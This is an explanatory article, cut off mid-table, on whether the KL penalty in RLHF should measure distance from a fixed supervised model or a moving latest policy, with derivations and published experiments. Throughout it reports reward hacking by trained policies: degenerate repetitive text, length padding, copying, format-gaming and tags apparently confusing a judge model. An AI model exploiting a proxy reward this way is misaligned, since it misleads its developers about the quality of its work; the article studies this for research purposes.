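# Choosing the reference policy for the KL penalty in RLHF: the supervised model or the latest iterate

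## The KL penalty and the models it compares

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model to give answers that people prefer. Developers start with a model that can already write, have it produce answers, score them, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scores usually come from a second neural network that predicts human preferences, sometimes wrongly. With enough training, these errors lead the model to produce badly written text that scores well. Most RLHF systems therefore subtract a penalty from the score when the model moves away from an earlier version of itself, called the reference policy or reference. The penalty is called the KL penalty because the movement is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

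Developers can keep the reference frozen throughout training or periodically replace it with a later copy of the model they are training. The formula for the penalty is the same in both cases, but with a frozen reference it measures how far the model has moved from the supervised model, and with an updated reference it measures how far the model has moved since the last replacement.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

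A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, a policy is any rule for choosing actions in given circumstances. Here the policy is the language model, the action is the next token, and the circumstances are the prompt plus the tokens already written. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sets out this correspondence term by term.

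The usual example of the full pipeline is OpenAI's InstructGPT, the work of Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. It has four stages:

1. In pretraining, a model (GPT-3 in this case) learns to predict the next token across a very large body of internet text.
2. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate demonstrations of good answers. InstructGPT's labelers wrote these for about 13,000 prompts. The result is the SFT model.
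3. Labelers then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. It outputs one number per answer, and the difference between two answers' numbers gives the log odds that a labeler would prefer the first.
4. In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy starts as a copy of the SFT model and answers about 31,000 prompts that carry no human labels. The reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm raises the probability of those that score well.

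Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so the procedure clearly had an effect. But most of the ranked answers in stage 3 came from supervised models, and only some came from policies that had been through stage 4, so the reward model was trained on comparatively little of the kind of text it later had to score. Its output is therefore a proxy reward, the number that training maximises, as distinct from the quality that people want. Overoptimisation occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Other runs take the proxy reward from a judge model, or from a rule that checks the answer to a maths problem.

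### The objective

With the penalty in place, training tries to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( policy ‖ reference )

where r(x, y) is the proxy reward for response y to prompt x, the average E runs over prompts and over responses that the policy itself writes, and the coefficient β sets how much each unit of distance costs. For a single response the quantity becomes r(x, y) − β · log( policy probability of y / reference probability of y ). Suppose the policy now gives a response 7.4 times the probability that the reference gives it. The natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2, so with β at 0.1 the response loses 0.2 units of reward. A response that the policy has made rarer than it was under the reference collects a small bonus, although averaged over the policy's own responses the charge can never drop below zero.

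The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the reward. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, rescaled their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the labelers' demonstrations had a mean reward of 0, which does not change the spread. Someone who copies β from one project to another without checking the spread of the rewards may set a much stronger or weaker penalty than they intend.

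*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the KL term. It keeps the policy's outputs near those the reward model saw in training, and it acts as an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. The KL equals a term that grows as the policy's text becomes less likely under the reference, minus the policy's entropy. The entropy term therefore makes the penalty smaller for a policy that spreads probability over many answers than for one that collapses onto a single answer.

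Both reasons depend on which model is the reference. If the reference now produces text that the reward model was not trained on, staying close to it no longer protects against the reward model's errors. If the reference's own distribution has narrowed, one of the penalty's two terms pulls the policy towards that narrow distribution.

### KL divergence and its two directions

For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the definition is

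KL( P ‖ Q ) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

with the sum over all outcomes x. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat, and the value is zero exactly when the two distributions agree. Take a prompt with two possible answers. The reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and after some training the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then

KL( policy ‖ reference ) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

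KL( reference ‖ policy ) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats

The first of these is the reverse KL, which the RLHF penalty uses, and the second is the forward KL. KL is not a distance in the mathematical sense because the order of its arguments affects its value, though practitioners often call it "KL distance", as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

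The reverse direction weights every outcome by the policy's probability, so the penalty is large when the policy gives substantial probability to something the reference considers unlikely. If the reference gives an answer a probability of 0.01 and the policy raises it to 0.5, the reverse KL is 1.61 nats and the forward KL is only 0.64. This kind of shift happens when the policy learns to produce an odd string that the reward model scores highly. The reverse direction is also more convenient because it averages over text the policy has already generated, so training code only has to compute the reference's probabilities for the same tokens.

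KL adds up over the tokens of a response, so the total for a response can be hundreds of times the per-token figure. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a KL of 8 nats on continuations 24 tokens long. That averages a third of a nat per token, close to the KL in the two-answer example above.

### The policy, the rollout policy and the reference

The terms "the old policy", "the initial policy" and "the reference" in accounts of RLHF can be confusing, and much of the confusion comes from the training algorithm. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT and the work before it. PPO takes a snapshot of the policy, samples a batch of responses from the snapshot, and then makes several gradient updates to the policy on that batch. Another network, the value model, predicts the eventual reward from an unfinished response. Its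 predictions help estimate each token's advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than expected.

The rollout policy is the snapshot that generated the batch. After the first update, the current policy differs slightly from it, and PPO corrects for this with a ratio, the current policy's probability for a token divided by the rollout policy's. PPO also clips this ratio, so that once the probability of a token with a positive advantage has risen by more than a set fraction ε, the objective stops rewarding further increases. For a token with a negative advantage, it stops rewarding further decreases once the probability has fallen by more than the same fraction.

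Clipping limits how far the policy moves on one batch but not how far it moves in total, because PPO takes a new snapshot before the next batch and the ratio starts again from 1. With ε at 0.2, a token that begins with a probability of 1% and gains a fifth on each of twenty batches ends at 38%. If that position is treated as a choice between this token and all others, no single batch takes the policy more than 0.01 nats from its snapshot, yet the policy finishes about 1.1 nats from where it began. Over thousands of batches, the policy can move almost anywhere while staying within the clipping range on each one. Clipping also enforces the limit on each batch only loosely. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) showed that a ratio already outside the range can keep moving outward, because updates from the rest of the batch still change the policy.

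The original PPO paper also tested a KL penalty with a coefficient β. That penalty used the forward KL divergence from the rollout policy to the updated policy, and it did worse than clipping in the paper's experiments. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) still presents a PPO-style objective in which β multiplies the divergence from the "old" policy. A KL coefficient in a paper's settings may therefore have nothing to do with the SFT model. Readers can check the formula to see which model the trained policy is compared with.

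The third model is the reference. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale et al., 2024) calls it the anchor and counts it among the extra copies that make RLHF use more memory than ordinary fine-tuning.

| Model | What it does | When its weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Learns from the reward | At every gradient update |
| Rollout policy | Writes the responses; centre of PPO's clipping range | Before every new batch |
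| Reference | Point from which the KL penalty measures | Never, or at intervals that the developer sets |

All three appear together in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which became the common choice for training on reasoning problems. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio but drops the value model. The rollout policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO also moves the KL term from the reward to the loss. The 2025 version of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that PPO has to hold the policy, the reference and a value model in memory, while GRPO has to hold only the policy and the reference. The rollout policy is not counted because the loss needs only its token probabilities, which are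 recorded when it writes the batch.

The published GRPO algorithm has three nested loops, one for each row of the table. The innermost loop updates the policy. The middle loop copies the policy into the rollout policy and samples a new batch. Each pass through the outermost loop, called a round, copies the policy into the reference, runs the other two loops, and then retrains the reward model. Removing the line that copies the policy into the reference each round, and setting the reference once at the beginning instead, gives the algorithm a fixed reference and leaves everything else unchanged.

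Rafailov and colleagues proposed Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) in 2023. It trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model or a rollout policy, and raises the policy-to-reference probability ratio of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. In the form Lambert gives, β multiplies the logarithms of those ratios and the reference is a fixed model, often the SFT model, so DPO also requires choosing a reference.

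### Where the penalty came from

Penalizing divergence from a frozen model predates RLHF on large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent neural network on existing data, froze one copy, and trained another with hand-written rewards and a penalty for diverging from the frozen copy. The two tasks were composing melodies and generating drug-like molecules, although Lambert lists the paper under dialogue agents in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training. Rules of music theory capture only part of what makes a melody good, and the team wanted to keep what the network had learned from real melodies. They also described a simpler variant that only adds the frozen copy's log probability to the reward. The best policy under that variant always picks the same token in the same situation. Subtracting the policy's own log probability as well turns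 the term into a KL penalty, and the best policy then varies its choice of token.

Jaques and colleagues mention two earlier methods related to theirs. Ψ-learning, from 2012, penalised divergence from the previous iteration's policy, and G-learning, from 2015, penalised divergence from a uniform distribution. A penalty with a moving reference therefore existed before anyone applied one with either a moving or a fixed reference to a large language model.

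Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Their reference was the pretrained model, which they first fine-tuned on a collection of books for the writing-style tasks. In those tasks the penalty served a third purpose, keeping the text coherent and on topic, because labelers judged only style. People preferred the model trained with 5,000 human comparisons to the untuned model 86% of the time. In the runs that kept collecting human data, the team retrained the reward model 19 times but did not change the reference. Stiennon and colleagues then used a model fine-tuned on the summarisation task itself as the reference, and Ouyang and colleagues used one fine-tuned on general instructions. The frozen SFT model became the standard reference.

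### Fixed, moving or none

Lambert's textbook describes a fixed reference as the most common choice, usually the instruction-tuned model, and adds that an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning can serve instead. A third option is to update the reference during training. DeepSeek's published algorithm does this, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the team also did it in practice, periodically setting the reference to the latest policy to balance exploration against stability.

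The third option, dropping the penalty, has gained ground. According to the textbook, most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty as of 2026, but Lambert's lecture from the same year lists prominent recipes for tool-using agents that have none, including GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3. In TMax, a recipe for terminal agents that Lambert worked on, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team settled on β = 0. Their main problem in long, many-turn tasks was drift from the rollout policy, which a penalty towards the SFT model is not suited to correct. Lambert attributes the trend to the use of rewards that a program can verify, which are much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models. This supports dropping the penalty when a program checks the answers, but much less strongly when the score comes from a learned reward model.

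## What happens when there is no penalty

With β at zero, training maximises only the proxy reward. The expected reward is an average over responses, so it can't exceed the reward of the best response, and the optimal policy gives all its probability to whichever response scores highest for each prompt. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and argue that the KL penalty prevents it. A policy that always gives the same response to a prompt has a KL of −log p from the reference, where p is the probability the reference gives that response. If the reference would write it once in a million attempts, the KL is 13.8 nats, and with β at 0.1 the penalty is about 1.4 units of reward.

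Real runs stop well short of that optimum. What they produce on the way depends on which texts the proxy reward overrates.

### Text that scores well and reads badly

Ziegler and colleagues printed samples from GPT-2 trained without the penalty. The task was to continue excerpts from novels in a positive tone, and the reward was the log odds that a text is positive, as estimated by a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. The samples include two continuations for each of three excerpts, and all six are identical: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" One excerpt describes a woman's love for a man and another discusses an aircraft that exploded. The policy's mean reward was about +8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability that the text is positive.

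The paper doesn't analyse why this string scored so well, but the classifier's training suggests a reason. The classifier learned to separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and people had written nearly all of them in recognisable English, so it wasn't trained to give nonsense a lower score. Satisfied customers use words like "easily" and "instantly", so repeating them probably counts as strong evidence of satisfaction, while words added for grammar would take up space without raising the score.

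Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization policies with weaker and weaker penalties, using a reward model trained on human comparisons of summaries. Labelers' approval first rose and then fell, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. One over-optimised summary, of a post by a 28-year-old who keeps putting off gymnastics, gives his age, hobby and excuses in ungrammatical fragments with runs of question marks, and ends with a plea to change this "policy". A plausible explanation is that labelers had favoured summaries that covered more of the post, and ungrammatical fragments fit more of it within the 48-token limit.

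Milder drift is harder to see because the text still reads well. The main policies in the same project, which were trained with the penalty, learned to write longer summaries than the supervised models. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of their advantage. Some of the extra length was useful because longer summaries can include more, but a reward model that has learned to prefer longer summaries will keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

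A KL penalty helps keep text fluent, but fluent text can still be bad. During Ziegler's project, a code change flipped the sign of the reward. Flipping the reward alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL term, so training pushed the policy toward low ratings while keeping its output close to natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy learned to write only that, however innocent the prompt. The team was asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

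Even with no sign errors and the KL penalty on, the summarisation policies in that project learned to copy. On news articles they copied whole sentences 98% of the time, and labelers preferred their summaries to human-written ones in 84% of comparisons. The team suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Copying probably added little KL, because copied sentences are ordinary English and the untuned model already copied some of the time.

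### An entropy bonus instead of a reference

The KL penalty partly acts as an entropy bonus. Ziegler's team tested whether an entropy bonus would be enough by itself. The continuations varied, but they were all similar nonsense. Most of them contained the phrase "Love this ride instantly", surrounded by the names Liam or Chloe and the fragment "prisingly", the end of "surprisingly". The mean score was again about +8.0.

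The mathematics explains the result. If there are N possible responses and the reference gives each of them the same probability, then

KL( policy ‖ uniform ) = log N − entropy of the policy

The KL divergence from a policy to a uniform reference is log N minus the policy's entropy, where N is the number of possible outputs. Log N is constant, so an entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform reference. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, that reference gives every 24-token string a probability of about e^−260, whether it is a sentence from a novel or a series of unrelated word fragments. The bonus therefore doesn't penalize incoherent text any more than coherent text.

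Suppose a fluent continuation scores 4, a nonsensical one scores 8, and the fluent one is e^60 times more probable under the pretrained model. With β at 1, the best policy under an entropy bonus produces the nonsense e^4 (about 55) times as often as the fluent text. With a KL penalty that uses the pretrained model as the reference, the best policy produces the fluent text e^56 times as often as the nonsense.

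A larger entropy bonus would not have fixed this, because nothing in the objective favoured English and more entropy would have meant more random text. Ziegler's team aimed for 30 nats of entropy. If that covers a whole 24-token continuation, it comes to 1.25 nats per token, about the same as choosing evenly among three or four tokens at every position.

### How true quality rises and then falls

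Samples show how text goes wrong, but finding out how far a policy can safely move requires measuring true quality at many points during training, which is expensive with human judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. They held out a tenth of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with PPO against a proxy, with the KL penalty set to zero, and recorded the gold score throughout training.

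They also tested best-of-n sampling, which doesn't train the policy. The SFT model generates n responses, and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. The distribution of selected responses also differs from the SFT model's, with a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

In both cases the gold score rose and then fell as the policy was optimised against the proxy. Let d be the square root of the KL from the SFT model, and let a and b be two constants fitted to the data (the paper writes them as α and β, but this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient). The curves that fit were

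best-of-n: gold score = d · ( a − b · d )

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · ( a − b · log d )

with the SFT model's own score set to zero. The team chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, where it still held. The reinforcement learning formula has less behind it, and it can't be right very close to the SFT model, where its slope becomes infinite.

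The second formula gives a rough estimate of how long the fall takes. The gold score peaks where log d = a/b − 1, at a value of b · d. It returns to zero when d is e times larger, which is a KL of about 7.4 times the KL at the peak. In runs without a penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the gold score peaks at step 1,000 and these trends continue, it will have lost all its gains by about step 2,700, while the proxy score keeps rising.

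Larger proxy reward models had a smaller coefficient b, so the gold score of their policies peaked higher and at a larger KL, while the coefficient a hardly changed. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Training for four epochs on the same comparisons did not improve the gold score, whereas four times as many distinct comparisons improved it substantially. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a better score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but both peaked at nearly the same KL.

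Two kinds of error contribute to these curves. In the first, the proxy equals the true reward plus random noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for noise that happens to be high. If the noise varies as much as the true reward does, only half of any apparent improvement is real. Because part of the improvement is still real, the true reward never falls in the simple version of this model. The second kind of error can make it fall. It occurs when the policy writes text unlike the reward model's training data and the proxy no longer tracks the true reward. Gao's team give length as an example. Longer answers may always be better among those in the training data, so the reward model learns to prefer length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any of them. The team had seen this happen in other experiments with InstructGPT. A penalty towards the SFT model addresses this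 second kind of error.

The gold model is also a flawed reward model, as one of the paper's examples shows. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among the first 10 samples, the answer the proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an explanation of potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55, which is higher than the gold score for the correct answer, a sponge. The curves measure how far one reward model departs from a larger one, and the team acknowledge that similarities between reward models may make the synthetic setting differ from work with people.

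The same pattern appears in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The fit had half the error of a quadratic in the KL. Adding a length correction changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not stop the decline, and may have made it worse. These methods have a reference policy built into their objective, so including one does not guarantee that the trained policy won't move too far from it.

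Gao's formula also predicts the result of training in rounds. If developers retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons k times, the constants stay the same, and the distances covered in each round add up, then the final gold score increases by b · d · log k. At the distance where a single-round run would peak, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the score. The paper did not test this. The predicted gain comes from new labels that cover the policy's current outputs, so it doesn't support replacing the reference while keeping the same reward model.

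### Whether a penalty does more than stopping early

Most of Gao's runs had no penalty, but one set varied its strength, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL from the SFT model, the gold score was the same for every penalty strength, including zero. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to the SFT model, so the team compared the penalty to early stopping. The penalised policies reached higher proxy scores at the same KL, so the gap between apparent and actual quality was wider with the penalty.

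This result does not show that the KL penalty is useless, although people often cite it as evidence of that. Early stopping prevents overoptimisation if someone stops the run at the right time, but a real project has no gold score to show when that is. Choosing β requires the same kind of knowledge. In practice, though, a policy trained with a strong enough penalty settles at some distance from the reference policy, while an unpenalised one keeps moving until training stops.

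Gao and colleagues add that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also point out that PPO already discourages movement away from a recent policy, which slows the growth of KL from the SFT model even in runs without a KL penalty. They did not know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

A later comparison favoured the penalty. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models on general instructions with learned reward models. They stopped every run early according to its win rate during training, and had GPT-4.1 Nano compare the final responses with reference answers. The 3-billion-parameter model won 26.3% of comparisons after supervised fine-tuning, 44.2% after reinforcement learning without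 a penalty and 52.8% with one. At 1.5 billion parameters the figures were 20.6%, 21.7% and 27.6%. The 0.5-billion-parameter model stayed at 12.8% without the penalty and reached 16.9% with it.

If a penalty were only a way to stop early, it should have added little to runs that already stopped early. Ackermann and colleagues made a single update per batch, so PPO-style clipping had no effect and their unpenalised policies were less constrained than Gao's. They also searched over several values of β and reported the best, which favoured the penalised runs. Even so, the gap between penalised and unpenalised runs is large enough at all three sizes that Gao's equivalence looks specific to one well-tuned PPO set-up.

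### A judge that can see the right answer

Ackermann's team tested whether a judge model that provides the proxy reward is hard to fool when it has the correct answer to compare with. They used GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the judge. The judge received the problem, the correct solution, and the policy's reasoning and answer, and gave a correctness score from 1 to 5, which the team rescaled to between 0 and 2. The policy also earned rewards for following the required format.

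They repeated the experiment, replacing the judge with a program that checked whether the final answer matched the correct one. The table gives accuracy on the test problems, with standard deviations over three random seeds for the smaller policy. Gradient regularisation, the paper's own proposal, penalises the size of the training gradient and uses no reference policy.

| Training | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B |
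|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7 ± 3.8% | 1.9% | 52.1 ± 0.3% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2 ± 1.7% | 55.5% | 44.2 ± 1.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0 ± 2.8% | 67.8% | 56.2 ± 1.0% | 75.7% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved more than a third of the problems before training and almost none after training against the judge without a penalty. The same model, trained on the same problems without a penalty, reached 72.9% when a program replaced the judge, so the collapse came from the judge's errors. With a KL penalty, training against the judge raised accuracy to 55.5%. Each condition was run only once at the larger size, but a gap of more than 50 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

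For the smaller policy, the penalty's advantage is 3.5 points, about the size of the variation between seeds. Without a penalty, this policy's judge score rose steeply while its accuracy peaked early and then declined. The policy added excessive brackets and new HTML tags to its answers. The judge's instructions used similar tags to mark off the problem, the policy's answer and the correct solution. The extra tags may therefore have led the judge to misidentify these parts, although the paper does not test this explanation.

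Better judges also helped. The team tried judges with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and the stronger judge without regularisation could match the weaker judge with gradient regularisation. Total training time was similar, at 88 and 84 minutes. How much a run needs a penalty depends on how good the proxy reward is, so improving the reward is sometimes a reasonable alternative.

### When a program checks the answer

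When the program did the checking, the small policy scored 44.2% with the KL penalty and 52.1% without it, a difference several times the variation between seeds. At 1.5 billion parameters, the penalty made almost no difference. The comparison somewhat favours the unpenalised runs, because the team tried two learning rates for them but carried over a β of 0.05 from their work with reward models without tuning it for maths. A smaller β might have closed the gap.

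It is not obvious why the penalty costs so much accuracy. Treat all the problems as alike, and consider the smallest change to the policy that would raise its accuracy from 3.0% to 52.1%. It makes correct responses more likely and changes nothing else. The KL is then

0.521 · ln(0.521/0.030) + 0.479 · ln(0.479/0.970) ≈ 1.15 nats

which costs 0.06 units of reward at β = 0.05. The gain from the extra correct answers, at 2 units each, is 0.98. The penalty therefore leaves correct answers highly profitable. But a policy in training changes much more than its rate of correct answers. Its wording, layout and length shift too, over hundreds of tokens, and it pays for all of that. The penalty also pulls against each update, which matters in a run with a limited number of steps.

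Several teams have dropped the penalty for reasoning tasks, for different reasons. The 2025 paper that introduced Dr. GRPO, a simplified GRPO, argues that a rule that checks answers is equally accurate on any text the policy writes, so the policy doesn't need to stay close to the SFT model's text. Removing the penalty also saves memory and computation. The DAPO paper, which ByteDance and Tsinghua University published the same year, argues that a model learning to produce long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Its ablation adds the components of the DAPO training recipe one at a time, but removing the KL term is not one of the steps, so the ablation does not show how much the removal contributed.

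Skywork-OR1 is a series of open reasoning models from 2025. Its developers tested the penalty more directly by comparing a small KL coefficient with none. In the second stage of training, the penalty pulled the policy back towards the reference until the two were close, and scores on competition maths improved little after that. The developers set the coefficient to zero for the models they released. Ackermann and colleagues report that GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 also train without the penalty.

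Another objection is that the penalty restricts the policy most where it most needs to change. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) trained small models to add numbers of limited length, then used reinforcement learning to extend them to longer ones. A pretrained model in this position is confident about most tokens and unsure about a few on which the answer depends, but the standard penalty treats them all alike. The study multiplied the penalty at each token by a measure of the pretrained model's certainty, raised to a power, so that the policy could change more freely where the pretrained model was unsure. This worked better than the standard penalty. The paper acknowledges that the method would not help where the pretrained model is confident and wrong, and addition is a much narrower task than general reasoning. But the result suggests that some of the harm comes from applying the penalty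 evenly, and that developers have options between a full penalty and none.

The Dr. GRPO argument assumes that the rule measures what the developers want, but in practice a rule is often a proxy too. In Ackermann's GSM8K runs, a response could earn up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 for its format. Without regularisation, the small policy concentrated on the format, which was easier, and ended with lower accuracy than under gradient regularisation. This happened even though the program checking the answers could not mark a wrong one as correct.

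A related problem appeared on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Ackermann's team sorted the test problems into five bands according to how well the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model did on problems of the same category and level. Without regularisation, accuracy rose in every band for the first 250 steps. By step 1,000 it had risen further on the easiest problems, from 87.0% to 87.9%, but had fallen in the other four bands, including from 76.2% to 73.9% in the second-easiest and from 15.2% to 14.3% in the hardest. With gradient regularisation, all five bands ended higher than at step 250. These changes are modest, and the team did not run MATH with a KL penalty, so the experiment shows a weakness of unregularised training but not that a reference policy would fix it. On GSM8K, where the team tested both methods, the KL penalty did not prevent either problem in a way that improved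 accuracy.

Behaviour that a rule-based reward doesn't measure can also drift. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1, by reinforcement learning from a base model, with rewards for correct answers and for format. The model's reasoning became hard to read and mixed languages within a single response, which the reward did not discourage because correctness did not depend on using one language. The objective included a KL term, but its coefficient was 0.001, so 100 nats of movement carried a penalty equal to only 0.1 units of reward. DeepSeek also moved the reference during training. The base model had learned from text in several languages, so switching between them may not have been especially improbable under the reference. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language and accepted a slight loss of accuracy. When developers can name the property they want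 to preserve, rewarding it directly is more precise than penalising all movement.

Some teams keep a penalty for stability. The ProRL paper, which describes an NVIDIA recipe for very long training runs, argues that the case for removing the penalty comes mostly from work that starts with base models. The ProRL team started from a model that could already reason coherently, and found that a KL term helped keep training stable and prevent the policy's entropy from collapsing. They also reset the reference during training, so their evidence does not support a penalty towards a permanently fixed model.

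It can be difficult to tell from a summary whether a recipe uses a KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues list Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 among the models that kept the penalty, while Lambert lists it among the recipes without one. Kimi K2's published objective includes a log ratio between the current policy and the policy that generated the rollouts, but no frozen SFT model. Whether this term counts as a KL penalty depends on the definition, but like PPO's clipping, it does not limit the policy's total distance from the supervised model.

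## How far a fixed and a moving reference let the policy go

For a given reference, reward and β, exactly one policy maximises the penalised objective, and it has a short formula. If the reference stays fixed, training longer only brings the model closer to that policy. If developers replace the reference with the trained model and continue with the same reward, the formula gives a new best policy further from the SFT model, by an amount that follows from simple algebra.

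### The best policy for one reference

For a single prompt, the best policy gives response y the probability

best policy(y) = reference(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the sum of reference(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) over all possible responses. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other policy does better, solve the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β · log( best policy(y) / reference(y) ) + β · log Z

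Putting this into the objective makes the reference cancel out, which leaves

E[ r ] − β · KL( policy ‖ reference ) = β · log Z − β · KL( policy ‖ best policy )

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The KL in the second term reaches its minimum of zero when the policy equals the best policy, so the objective has its maximum there, β · log Z. This result also appears as a lemma in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

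A language model has too many possible responses for anyone to compute Z, but Z cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. Moving from the reference to the best policy multiplies the odds of one response against another by exp(reward difference / β). If a response scores one unit higher than another, its odds are multiplied by 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A response with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability, whatever its reward.

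*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* presents the formula as an instance of Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior, with β setting how much weight the evidence carries. On this reading, developers first choose a target distribution by choosing the reference, the reward and β, and then separately choose an algorithm to approximate it. Replacing the reference therefore changes the target. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian reading offers little guidance on choosing hyperparameters such as β.

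The best policy is at most R/β nats from its reference, where R is the width of the range of rewards for a prompt. Moving away from the reference can raise the expected reward by at most R, and the penalty subtracts β for every nat, so any policy beyond that limit scores worse under the objective than the reference does. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.1, the limit is 10 nats per response. With β at 0.001, it is 1,000 nats, which hardly constrains the policy.

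### Resetting the reference after every round

Now suppose that developers train until the policy reaches the optimum, copy it into the reference, and repeat with the same reward model and the same β. The first round multiplies the SFT model's probabilities by exp(r/β), the second multiplies the result by exp(r/β) again, and so on:

policy after i rounds = SFT · exp( i · r/β ) / Z

with a new Z to normalise it. A single run with the SFT model as a fixed reference and a coefficient of β/i has exactly the same best policy. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 therefore end where one long run at β = 0.01 would. The limit on the distance from the SFT model becomes i · R/β, so it grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while under a fixed reference it stays at R/β.

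In this idealised setting, resetting the reference is just a gradual way of weakening the penalty, although Ackermann and colleagues argue from experiments that resets also steer training towards regions where the reward is more accurate. In Bayesian terms, resetting is odd because it uses the previous posterior as the new prior without any new evidence. The reward model is the same each time, so the procedure counts the same evidence i times.

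The update is also a standard one in optimisation, where it goes by the name of mirror descent. Mirror descent takes a series of steps, each of which maximises the objective minus a charge for distance from the current point. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, base a training algorithm on it, with the previous policy as the reference at every iteration. They list three properties of the exact update when rewards are bounded:

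- The expected reward never falls from one step to the next.
- The KL between successive policies is bounded.
- After T steps, the expected reward is within an amount proportional to 1/T of the best achievable.

These properties are reassuring if the reward is accurate, but with a proxy reward they guarantee that the policy keeps approaching the highest-scoring outputs. Developers add a penalty to prevent this distribution collapse.

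### An example with three responses

In a simple example, a prompt has three possible responses. The SFT model gives an ordinary answer with probability 0.60, a better answer with probability 0.39, and an exploit, meaning a bad response that the reward model overrates, with probability 0.01. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 3 respectively, and β is 1. The table shows the best policy after each round when the reference moves to the latest policy between rounds.

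| | SFT model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
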